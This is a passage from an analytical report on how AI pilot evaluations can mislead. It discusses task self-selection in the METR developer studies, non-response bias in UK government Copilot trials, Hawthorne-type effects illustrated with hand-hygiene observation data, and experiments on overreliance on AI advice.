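Task selection can also make a tool look worse than it is. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when studying software developers. In early 2025, it found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. That August, it began a new experiment with a larger group and newer tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

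The 57 developers worked on their own projects for $50 an hour. They described each task in advance, and a random draw then determined whether they could use AI for it. They recorded how long the work took, for more than 800 tasks in all. METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
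| Late 2025, ten developers from the first study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The intervals for late 2025 include zero, so these data alone do not establish that AI saved any time. But METR believes it did, and considers the estimates a likely lower bound on the true gain.

It gives two main reasons. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR thinks these were the people who expected most from it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The lower pay, a third of the $150 an hour in the first study, probably made the problem worse.

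One missing task can greatly change the measured saving. In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving is 10%. METR's analysis averages proportional changes, so a long task counts no more than a short one. By that method, the saving is 28% with all ten tasks and 10% without the long one.

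The lower-bound argument assumes that developers know where AI will help them. That is open to doubt, since the developers in METR's first study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A reanalysis of the new data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers weak support for the assumption. It found a speed-up of 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after seeing that it widened the difference, and gave no margin of error.

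TFD also estimated the speed-up across the full set of tasks. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing from the data, and that the missing developers gained as much as the best one observed, whose speed-up was 25%. This gave a speed-up of about 20%, against 6% in the raw data. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high figure, but the true speed-up could be higher. If developers withheld tasks with savings as large as 90%, as the remark about 2 and 20 hours suggests, the remaining data would not show it.

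METR listed other problems, not all of which bias the results in a clear direction. Some developers did not finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, their absence would also hide part of AI's benefit. Some developers produced work of different quality with and without AI. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

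### Why an office pilot tends to err the other way

Developers in METR's study withheld the tasks best suited to AI because each task they submitted had a 50% chance of having to be done without it. Staff in office pilots have the opposite incentive because they rarely lose access to the tool, so they use it where they expect it to help and do the rest as before.

Project teams make the same choice on a larger scale. *WhatsCode* (2025), an account of AI development tools at WhatsApp, acknowledges that the company picked uses with a clear business need and good technical prospects, and that this may overstate how well AI would do on randomly chosen tasks.

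Failures are especially likely to stay hidden when pilot users avoid tasks they know the assistant does badly. An experienced analyst who knows that the assistant makes mistakes with long spreadsheets will not give it one, so the pilot records no such errors. After rollout, a colleague who doesn't know this will give it a long spreadsheet.

AI can also change which tasks people take on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for things that would not have been worth doing before, such as an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project. Counting the hours needed to build that dashboard by hand as time saved would overstate the tool's benefit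 in a pilot, because nobody would have spent those hours.

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from choosing which tasks enter the study. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason developers had for refusing to take part. But the researchers chose the task themselves, and a speed-up of 1.8 times on one script may not apply to other work.

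### Staff who chose their own task

The Central Bank of Ireland let staff choose a task, then assigned the AI tool by lottery. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 143 staff, about 7% of the bank's workforce. In the document task, participants answered 12 questions about an insurer's annual solvency report, and independent graders marked each answer from 0 to 4. In the data task, participants found or calculated 40 values from an insurer's figures. Everyone first took a shorter test without AI.

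| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document task, average mark out of 4 | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Document task, minutes | 50 | 33 |
| Data task, correct values out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data task, minutes | 32.5 | 33.5 |

AI improved quality by 17% on documents and reduced it by 12% on data. It cut the time spent on documents by 34% but did not significantly change the time spent on data.

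Technical and data professionals had mostly chosen the data task, which explains the control group's high score. People who got 91% of the values right without help could gain at most 3.5 points from AI, but their scores could fall much further. In the shorter test, 49 of the 67 people on the data task got full marks. If a tool helps people who struggle with data, that benefit could hardly have shown up in this group.

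Self-selection is a less certain cause of the loss. Fitzpatrick and colleagues call it one possible reason, but they found no significant difference between stronger and weaker participants in how AI affected their data results. Only 18 people made a mistake in the shorter test, too few to settle the matter. Some errors also had little to do with expertise. Several participants left a key word such as "ratio" out of the question they typed, and the tool answered a different question. Less skilled staff might gain more from the tool than the specialists did, or they might be worse at noticing its mistakes.

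The lottery made the comparison fair within each task, but different kinds of people did the two tasks, so the difference between the document and data results mixes the effect of the task with the effect of the person. The bank considered assigning tasks at random but decided against it for fear that people would drop out. About a quarter dropped out anyway, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues would randomise the tasks in a future trial.

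The choice of questions within a task also affected the results. One section of the insurer's report was enough to answer whether it clearly identified the board's responsibilities, and the average mark on that question was 2.56 with AI and 1.14 without. The question about the firm's business model required information from the whole report, and the average mark was 1.1 with AI and 1.93 without. In a job made up only of these two kinds of question, AI would lower the average mark if more than about 63% were of the second kind. The control group also answered some questions with only "yes" or "no", which earned few marks, while the tool usually wrote a fuller reply.

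The bank's tools ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Newer models may do better on the same questions, but an average score will still depend on which questions the evaluators include.

### Collections of successful cases

A manager planning a pilot may turn to published accounts of companies where AI has worked, but the cases in these accounts are chosen after the results are known. Pereira and colleagues studied 51 cases from 41 organisations. Each system had to be in live use, staff had to have relied on it for at least three months, the business benefit had to be measurable, and other teams or units had to be able to adopt it. The researchers held at least one hour-long interview per company with executives and project leaders, and added internal documents where companies supplied them. They acknowledge that most of the data are self-reported and that the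 sample favours positive outcomes.

A collection of successful projects can show that something is possible, but finding what separates success from failure requires the failures too. Pereira and colleagues emphasise executives who stay with a project through setbacks. In every case they could track, the executive who had overseen a failed attempt also led the one that worked. Suppose that 80% of successful projects had such a sponsor. If 80% of abandoned projects did too, the sponsor made no difference, but a sample of successes would look the same as if the sponsor had.

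Some findings follow almost directly from the entry requirements. The researchers report that security stopped none of the projects they studied, but a project it had stopped would not have been in live use. Their list of earlier failures includes legal or compliance teams blocking a project, in 18% of cases. The finding that messy data need not stop a project has the same weakness, since a company whose data had stopped its project could not qualify.

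The most consequential example concerns human review. Where AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people checked only the exceptions, the median productivity gain was 71%, compared with 30% where people approved every output. Pereira and colleagues note that the two approaches may reflect different types of task, and that high-stakes decisions need human review. Selection is another reason for caution, because the sample would exclude a company that adopted the lighter review, suffered a serious error and switched the system off.

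## Who reports back and what they can notice

Evaluators learn about a pilot mostly from its participants. Even when the organisation chose those participants well, failures can stay hidden if they do not notice errors or do not report them.

Non-response bias follows the same arithmetic as volunteer bias. The average among people who reply differs from the average among all participants by:

(1 − response rate) × (average among those who reply − average among those who do not)

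If 32% of pilot users answer a survey, and 90% of them like the tool compared with 60% of those who don't answer, the survey overstates the tool's popularity by about 20 percentage points. A low response rate doesn't bias the result when both groups have had the same experience, but evaluators can rarely check this because they have no answers from the people who didn't respond.

### A pilot with a random draw

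The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 Copilot licences for October to December 2024. Volunteers took about 70% of them, and the department gave the rest to a random sample of UK-based staff, stratified by directorate and grade so that the pilot would better represent the department. This was an unusually good design because it gave the tool to people who had not asked for it.

The main source of evidence was a one-week diary that licence holders kept in November. For each task, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, and whether they had used and checked the output. On a last sheet, they answered questions about the pilot as a whole. The department also wanted diaries from people who had never opened Copilot. It received 312 diaries in all, and 300 of the people who wrote them agreed to have them analysed.

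Volunteers wrote 82% of the 300 usable diaries and randomly chosen staff wrote 18%, which gives approximate response rates for each group.

| | Volunteers | Randomly chosen staff |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | about 700 | about 300 |
| Usable diaries | about 246 | about 54 |
| Response rate | about 35% | about 18% |

The department's overall response rate of 32% implies that it counted slightly fewer than 1,000 licence holders, so both rates may be a point or two higher. Either way, volunteers were about twice as likely to reply. In the department's own test, the probability of so large an imbalance arising by chance was about one in a million. Randomly selected users made up 30% of the pilot but only 18% of the people in its main results.

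### Why equal satisfaction is only partly reassuring

Among the 300 diary writers, 72% were satisfied with Copilot, 8% were neutral and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Nearly all of the rest skipped the question. The department compared the two groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher, and found no significant difference in satisfaction or in willingness to recommend Copilot to a colleague. Satisfaction also did not vary with previous experience of AI.

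This is evidence against volunteer bias in satisfaction. If only enthusiasts liked Copilot, the staff who got it by lot should have been lukewarm, but those who replied were not. Unlike the Department for Work and Pensions estimates, the comparison doesn't depend on a statistical model or on recollections of past interest in AI.

The comparison could still have missed a substantial difference. If the randomly chosen staff skipped the satisfaction question as often as everyone else, only about 44 of them answered it. A rough calculation that treats satisfaction as a yes-or-no answer suggests that the comparison had about an even chance of missing a true gap of nine percentage points.

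A bigger problem is that the department chose these staff at random to receive licences, but the 54 who sent in diaries chose to do so. In an invented example, 88% of the volunteers come to like Copilot, compared with 45% of the randomly chosen staff. Of those who like it, 40% send in a diary, and nobody else does. The department then receives 246 diaries from volunteers and 54 from the others, matching the actual counts, and every writer is satisfied. The real diaries included some neutral and unhappy users, so the truth cannot be this extreme, but the volunteers' higher response rate may reflect greater enthusiasm for Copilot.

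The difference in response rates may also be due to the volunteers' promise to take part in the evaluation, which only about a third of them kept. The department mentions no such condition for the staff it picked at random. If the promise explains the difference, the response rates show little about the volunteers' opinion of Copilot.

The department decided from these tests that it did not need to weight the results and could treat respondents as representative of its staff. The tests do not support so strong a conclusion. The department did warn that the sample might have biases it could not identify.

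Satisfaction is also a poor guide to what a tool achieves. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of engineers in a survey of 2,898 were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, though around 60% said it had saved them less than an hour. The Department for Business and Trade compared its volunteers with its randomly chosen staff on satisfaction, training hours and number of tasks recorded. It lists no comparison of how often the two groups checked the output or came across false information, which would have been more useful for predicting failures.

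### What the usage logs could and could not show

Microsoft's dashboard recorded use by everyone with a licence, including people who sent no diary. In an average week, 64% of licence holders used Copilot at least once. On an average working day 30% did, with a peak of 50% on 8 October. Each person averaged 72 actions over the whole pilot, or 1.14 per working day.

About a third of licence holders did not use Copilot during the main diary week, while only 3% of diary writers said they had not used it at all during the pilot. These figures measure different things, since someone can skip a week and still use the tool at other times, but people who rarely opened Copilot probably wrote few of the diaries.

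The department could not test this by comparing the logged use of people who replied with that of people who did not, because the dashboard gave no figures for individuals.

For its later research, the department also chose its 13 interviewees and the Copilot users in its observed sessions from people who had submitted a diary. It found non-users for comparison by asking diary writers to name a colleague. Two interviewees had not used Copilot, but they too had submitted a diary. The department set out to interview people in 16 types of role and reached 13, missing science and engineering, internal audit and legal staff. It still concluded from the interviews that Copilot suited legal roles less well, which may be true, but it had not interviewed anyone in a legal role.

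### Two meanings of "no"

The department asked the 300 diary writers whether Copilot had ever given them false or misleading information presented as fact. Of these, 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% did not know, 3% had not used it and 22% gave no answer. The department could not tell whether the people who skipped the question had failed to spot errors, forgotten them or preferred not to say. But 19% also skipped the question about satisfaction, so most of the missing answers probably came from people who did not finish the last sheet.

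The "no" answers are harder to interpret. Someone may say no because Copilot made no mistakes, or because it made some and they did not notice. Suppose that a share e of its responses contain false information and that users notice a share d of those. The probability that someone who has received n responses truthfully answers "no" is:

(1 − e × d)^n

The answers can therefore show e × d, but not e or d separately. Of the diary writers who gave a definite answer, 66% said no. At 1.14 actions per working day, with one response to each, a typical licence holder had received about 45 responses by the diary week. Together, these figures imply that e × d is about 0.9%.

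That figure could come from a tool that is wrong 0.9% of the time and has users who catch every mistake, or from one that is wrong 9% of the time and has users who catch one mistake in ten. If users accept the errors they miss, overreliance is zero in the first case and 90% in the second. The 0.9% is a rough estimate because people differ in how much they use Copilot and how carefully they read, but a better estimate would still not separate the two cases. Careful users would also report more errors than careless ones with the same tool, so a pilot with few reported errors may be the more worrying one.

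The interviews suggest that people varied a good deal in how likely they were to notice errors. Those who used Copilot only to improve the tone of emails rarely encountered false information. Some admitted that they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it, and some doubted that they could spot errors at all. In the diaries, staff said that checking took less time than it would have without Copilot for 51% of emails and 48% of meeting notes. They may have had less to correct, or they may have trusted Copilot more. Diaries can't distinguish between these explanations, but experiments that plant known errors can.

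At the Department for Work and Pensions, 85% of users who replied rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting summaries as good or very good. Interviewees said they were confident because they knew the material and could compare the summary with what they remembered. They also valued Copilot for catching up after an absence, one of the situations where it helps most, but they then had nothing to compare the summary with and were least able to notice a mistake.

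### Diaries against observed work

The Department for Business and Trade tried to check the diaries by watching people work. In early 2025, 11 members of staff did short fictional tasks, some with Copilot and some without, while a researcher watched their screens. A second researcher then marked the results out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Saving per use in the diaries | Observed time, with / without Copilot | Observed accuracy, with / without Copilot |
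|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 36 minutes | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | none | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 |
| Summarising reports | 48 minutes | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 |

Diary writers believed that Copilot had sped up their data analysis, but observed users took over four minutes longer with it and made more mistakes. The diaries showed no time saving on slides, while observed users finished nearly eight minutes sooner with Copilot but made much less accurate slides. Self-reports can therefore understate time savings as well as overstate them.

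Only three people with Copilot and three without did the data and slide tasks, and only three with and two without did the summary and the email. One slow or unskilled participant could reverse any row of the table. Three whole-number marks cannot average 1.5, so the marker must have given half marks or had an output missing. The department rightly treated the sessions as supplementary, but it also concluded that they showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias had little effect on the reported time savings. That conclusion is too generous, because two of the four tasks contradicted the diaries.

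The savings in the table already include a correction. If someone did not use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as lost instead of saved. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss.

Multiplying each task's average saving by the number of times staff recorded the task gives a total saving of about 55 minutes per diary writer per working day before the correction and about 25 minutes after it. More than half of the apparent saving came from output that people threw away or work they would not otherwise have done. But the correction covers only waste that users knew about. If an analyst unknowingly put a wrong total from Copilot into a briefing, the diary would still show a saving.

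### How fast the work feels

All of these figures depend on users' estimates of how long a task would have taken without the tool. The best-known test of such estimates is METR's early-2025 study of software developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

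| Change in time per task with AI | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but developers believed it had taken about 80. Economists had forecast that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts had forecast 38%.

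The measured times were themselves largely self-reported, since the developers recorded how long they spent on each task. They could tell long tasks from short ones in advance, as their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged the difference that AI made, even though each had done about seven tasks without AI and eight or nine with it during the study. An office worker who uses Copilot for every email has less basis for judging that difference.

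Becker and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might make it feel quicker, but the evidence was mixed. Screen recordings showed that developers wrote less code with AI and instead spent time prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it.

The slowdown is specific to its time and setting. The developers were experts with an average of five years' experience on very large projects, and newer tools have long since replaced the ones they used. METR (2026) thinks that AI probably does speed such developers up now, but still considers developers' own estimates of their gains potentially quite unreliable. The study shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them any time at all, even immediately after using it, but it does not show that office staff misjudge Copilot by the same amount, or even in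 the same direction.

### A balanced sample that mostly stayed silent

An organisation can choose its participants carefully and still lose the benefit when it collects their feedback. In May 2024 the Fraunhofer Society, a German research organisation with about 32,000 employees, gave Copilot licences to 550 of them. Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, call this group a quota sample. Fraunhofer's institutes and central units nominated people so that the group would resemble the workforce in institute, age, gender, type of work and experience with AI.

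A survey at the end of 2024 had 106 usable respondents, or 19% of licence holders, and another in spring 2025 had 90, or 16%. The quotas controlled who got a licence but not who replied, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that interested users were probably more likely to take part. They calculated that they would need about 380 responses to draw valid conclusions about the whole workforce, but that number assumes a roughly random sample, so more replies from the same kind of people would not have made the results representative.

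Few people answered both surveys, which makes change over time hard to interpret. On a scale from −3 to +3, scientists' average rating of Copilot's usefulness rose from 0.42 to 1.09. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the scientists were learning to use it, but disappointed scientists may also have stopped replying. The number of scientists who replied fell from 66 to 51. If the 15 fewer were all people who had left, and they had given an average rating of −1.9, the average would have risen by this much without anyone changing their mind. Turnover was actually greater, so a smaller difference in ratings between those who left and those who replied later could have produced the same rise.

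Both surveys also asked about harm from incorrect output. The average answers were between −2.3 and −2.5, close to the bottom of the scale, although respondents rated output quality as only slightly positive. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to trust that use was under control, or to good checking routines. Respondents may also have been unaware of harm, for example when a colleague relied on a faulty summary and never traced the mistake back to Copilot.

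### Twenty-six minutes a day

The British figure of 26 minutes saved a day has the same weaknesses. Near the end of its cross-government trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It averaged the answers, using the midpoint of each range and 60 minutes for the top one, and converted the resulting 26 minutes into 13 working days a year. There was no comparison group, and nobody measured how long any task took.

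Only 36% of the 20,000 licence holders replied. Just 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, but usage data showed that about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. These two measures differ, but if the inactive 20% saved no time and active non-respondents saved as much as active respondents, the average time saved falls to about 21 minutes. If no non-respondents saved any time, it falls to about 9 minutes, but that assumption is too harsh because many of them were using Copilot.

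The corrected diaries from the Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations in the trial, give an estimated saving of about 25 minutes a day, close to the trial's figure of 26. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures come from people who chose to reply and had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. If they shared a tendency to misjudge this, as METR's developers did, the two figures would agree even though both were wrong.

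The Government Digital Service noted that the savings were self-reported and advised readers to consider other research on what such figures mean in practice. A minister was less careful in a written statement published on 2 June (UK Parliament, 2025), calling the methodology "robust" and the findings "eye-opening".

Something similar happened to the Department for Business and Trade's results. The 72% satisfaction figure represents 215 people, out of about 1,000 with a licence. Civil Service World's news story *Copilot* (2025) reported it as more than two-thirds of "those participating", although it gave the 32% response rate further down. The department's own blog post, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), correctly attributes the 72% to diary respondents but omits the response rate. It names accuracy as one of the trial's four aims, yet its key findings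 leave out the answers about false information.

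## How being watched, trained and new to the tool changes behaviour

A pilot with a well-chosen sample and accurate reports can still mislead if participants behave differently than they will after rollout. Evaluators often call any such difference a Hawthorne effect, but that label can cover at least four influences, some of which continue after the pilot ends.

| Influence | Possible change during the pilot | After rollout |
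|---|---|---|
| Being observed | Staff check output more carefully, or avoid uses that might look bad | Ends, unless the employer keeps watching in a way that staff notice |
| Wanting to please the evaluator | Staff use the tool because the evaluator seems to want them to | Ends with the evaluation, though staff may still want to please a manager who backs the tool |
| Novelty | Staff experiment more, but with less skill | Fades with time, whatever the organisation does |
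| Training and support | Staff learn the tool's limits and have someone to ask | Lasts if the organisation keeps paying for it |

In the World Bank's *A proposed taxonomy of behavioral responses to evaluation*, the economist Jed Friedman uses "Hawthorne effect" only for a response to being observed. He uses "Spotlight effect" for a response to receiving the programme being tested, whether from excitement at a change of routine or a wish to please the evaluators. If evaluators watch both groups equally in a pilot with a comparison group, any effect of observation on ordinary work should largely cancel out, but a Spotlight effect would not, because only the licence holders receive the new tool.

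A comparison group cannot cancel out any effect of observation on how much people check AI output. Staff without a licence have no output to check, so if being watched makes people check more, only the licence holders' behaviour changes.

Training and support differ from observation and novelty because they do make people better at using the tool. Their effect is misleading only if the organisation credits it to the tool and then rolls the tool out without training or support.

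### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

The Hawthorne effect takes its name from a Western Electric telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, researchers varied the lighting in three departments where women assembled relays and wound coils of wire. In the usual telling, output rose every time the lighting changed, even when the researchers dimmed it, because the workers were responding to the attention.

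Scholars believed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments had been destroyed, but Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, traced them to archives in Milwaukee and Boston. They concluded that the famous pattern was "entirely fictional". The engineers changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so each new level began on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting had not changed, because Saturday output was always very low.

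The seasons made the results similarly hard to interpret. In the first winter, output in all three rooms rose to about 10% above its starting level, then fell back when the experiments paused in April. The next year the researchers changed the lighting in only one room. Output there peaked at about 20% above its starting level, but it also rose in the other two rooms, and it fell again in all three in the summer.

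Levitt and List did find weaker signs of an effect. After they adjusted for weather, day of the week and long-term trends, output was 3% to 4% higher during experiments. The difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room, month and year, so it may have had another cause. Output also responded more to artificial light, which the workers knew the researchers controlled, than to daylight. But a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

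Evaluators of AI pilots can easily repeat the mistake about seasons. The Department for Business and Trade ran its pilot from October to December, when workloads may differ from those in summer. An evaluator who compared staff before and after they received licences could mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the tool. At Hawthorne, the seasonal effect was visible in the two rooms where no experiments took place.

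### What reviews of the effect found

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to detect or measure the effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind. The 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave a pooled odds ratio of 1.17 (95% CI 1.06 to 1.30). If half of a group would do something anyway, that ratio means about 54% do it when they take part in a study.

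The average combines very different results. For the five randomised trials in the pool, the ratio was only 1.06, and the confidence interval included no effect. For the eight studies in which people were observed or knew that researchers were studying them, it was 1.21. McCambridge and colleagues warned against relying on the pooled figures because the studies had tested such different things. They concluded that taking part in research can change behaviour, but little is certain about how much, when or why. Only two studies found effects lasting longer than six months, and both relied on self-reports.

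In the review's six studies on the effect of simply answering questions, the ratio was 1.07 (95% CI 1.00 to 1.15). A question can draw attention to something people had not considered. The Department for Business and Trade asked its diary writers, task by task, whether they had checked Copilot's output, and some may have started checking because of the question. However, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a similar prompt and found little change. Overreliance was 34.8% when users of an AI assistant had to report how much they trusted it, compared with 37.2% when they did not.

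An older review, *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989), found almost no effect. It examined studies that included an extra control group, in which students did not get the new teaching method but got something meant to match its side effects, such as attention from the researchers, an equally novel activity, or the knowledge that they were in an experiment. Across 38 comparisons with untreated groups, these extras had a weighted average effect of 0.01 standard deviations (95% CI −0.07 to 0.08). The teaching methods themselves had an average effect of 0.20.

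The two reviews may differ because the effect of being observed depends on how much control people have over the outcome. Attention may not help a pupil read better, but people can easily wash their hands or fill in a form when someone is looking. Checking AI output takes both skill and effort, and observation is more likely to change the effort. This explanation is an inference that neither review tested. Another possible reason is that over half of the education studies involved children, who may be less sensitive to being studied.

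### Hand washing in hospitals

Hand washing by hospital staff is the best-measured parallel to checking AI output. Both are dull precautions that people know they should take but can easily skip, usually without traceable consequences.

Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, studied two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Sensors on the hand-rub dispensers and an infrared camera recorded each occasion when staff should have cleaned their hands and whether they did. From July to December 2020, a doctor also observed staff for up to 15 minutes a day.

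| Who was counting | Doctor present? | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Yes | 64.7% of 484 occasions |
| The electronic system | Yes | 70.6% of 490 occasions |
| The electronic system | No | 40.3% of 26,421 occasions |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because the same equipment produced both figures, so the gap cannot be due to people and machines counting differently. The equipment recorded compliance 30 percentage points higher when a doctor was in the room.

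The observers wore their uniforms and did not reveal their purpose. If asked, they said they were looking for problems in the unit that needed correcting, and as far as they knew, the staff never learned about the audit. So the staff were apparently reacting to a colleague's presence, without knowing that anyone was measuring their hand washing. The study was small, covered only two rooms during the pandemic, and had frequent technical trouble while the researchers were validating the system.

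*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger comparison from a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The study used 38 open observers, mostly nurses, and 93 covert ones, mostly medical students on placement. The students memorised what they saw as short codes and wrote the codes down later. The researchers then matched 3,047 pairs of open and covert observations by department, occupation, place and time.

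| Group | Open observation | Covert observation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 78% | 55% | 24 points |
| Nurses | 84% | 54% | 30 points |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% | 11 points |
| Intensive care | 81% | 69% | 11 points |
| Outpatient clinics | 65% | 24% | 41 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

Nurses appeared to wash their hands far more often than physicians under open observation, but did so slightly less often under covert observation. Who did the observing may explain part of this reversal, since nurses did most of the open observing and medical students most of the covert observing, although both had the same training and passed the same test. A manager who used the open figures to decide where to send trainers would still have risked choosing the wrong group.

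Wu and colleagues also listed earlier results. The gap between open and covert observation was 7 to 16 points in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points in later studies using a new World Health Organization standard. In one medical ward, the gap between human observers and an automated system was 55 to 64 points, but different counting methods may account for some of that.

The effect does not necessarily wear off. Friedman noted that teachers and health workers seem to get used to observation fairly quickly, yet the Taiwanese hospital had observed hand washing openly since 2009 and still had a 24-point gap in 2012 and 2013, possibly because the observers came and went, so staff could notice when a session had started. Office workers might likewise get used to a constantly running log but not to occasional visits from an evaluator.

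Applying these figures to AI is an inference, and none of the government pilots of Copilot measured how often staff checked its output when they believed nobody would know. If staff checked 65% of outputs during a pilot and 40% afterwards, and checking always caught an error, the share of errors that got through would rise from 35% to 60%, about 1.7 times as many, with the same tool and the same users.

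The real change could be smaller, because an evaluator who reads diaries is less noticeable than a doctor standing by the bed and cannot see whether someone has checked a summary. It could also be larger, because cleaning one's hands takes seconds, while checking a long document may take more time than the assistant saved.

### Raising the cost of a mistake

Observation might affect checking because it makes mistakes more costly to the person who makes them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set out a model of this choice. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. Either way they gain a reward if the answer is right and pay a penalty if it is wrong, but working it out also costs effort. A rational person who wants the best result for themselves accepts the AI's answer when:

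chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that they would be right − effort / (reward + penalty)

In an invented example, an analyst working alone is right 90% of the time, the effort feels like a cost of £1, and the reward and penalty together are worth £5. The last term is then £1/£5, or 20 percentage points, so the analyst accepts the AI's answer unexamined if it is right at least 70% of the time. During a pilot, a mistake is more embarrassing because an evaluator reads the results. If this raises the combined reward and penalty to £20, the term falls to 5 points and the threshold rises to 85%. When the evaluator leaves, the threshold falls back to 70%, although the analyst's attitude to AI has not changed.

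The model assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are, which is rarely true. But recent experiments support its prediction that higher stakes reduce overreliance without ending it.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 450 online participants reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had set it to give wrong answers on some puzzles. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Those who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. The paid group also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were not rejecting the chatbot's advice indiscriminately.

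The experiment combined money with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. Feedback may have mattered a great deal, and few office workers get it. For example, nobody tells a policy adviser within seconds that a summary has left out the main objection.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) varied the financial stakes without giving feedback. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The questions were chosen because the AI model used in the study nearly always got them wrong. In the experiments with stakes, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing. The table gives the results for 843 people who saw a reminder of the stakes before every question.

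| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, without AI | 32% | 41% |
| Declined to answer, with AI | 2% | 8% |
| Correct, without AI | 28% | 27% |
| Correct, with AI | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, participants asked the AI for help on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they were right more often. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI, and they rarely admitted that they did not know. In an earlier experiment, the researchers mentioned the stakes only once, at the start, and the money had no significant effect on how often people declined to answer. Repeated reminders may therefore matter, and people in a pilot with weekly surveys and progress meetings get many more of them than they would in ordinary work.

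These experiments used puzzles and film trivia, and their AI was wrong far more often than an office assistant would be, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Paying people to think for themselves can also backfire. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify 30 distorted images with AI advice, under three pay schemes with the same maximum payout. A bonus for correct independent answers reduced overreliance and improved results when it applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence. When the bonus applied to every image, some participants gave up accuracy to earn it. Similarly, if a pilot counts the outputs staff mark as "checked", staff could mark more of them without checking any more carefully.

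### When watched staff hold back

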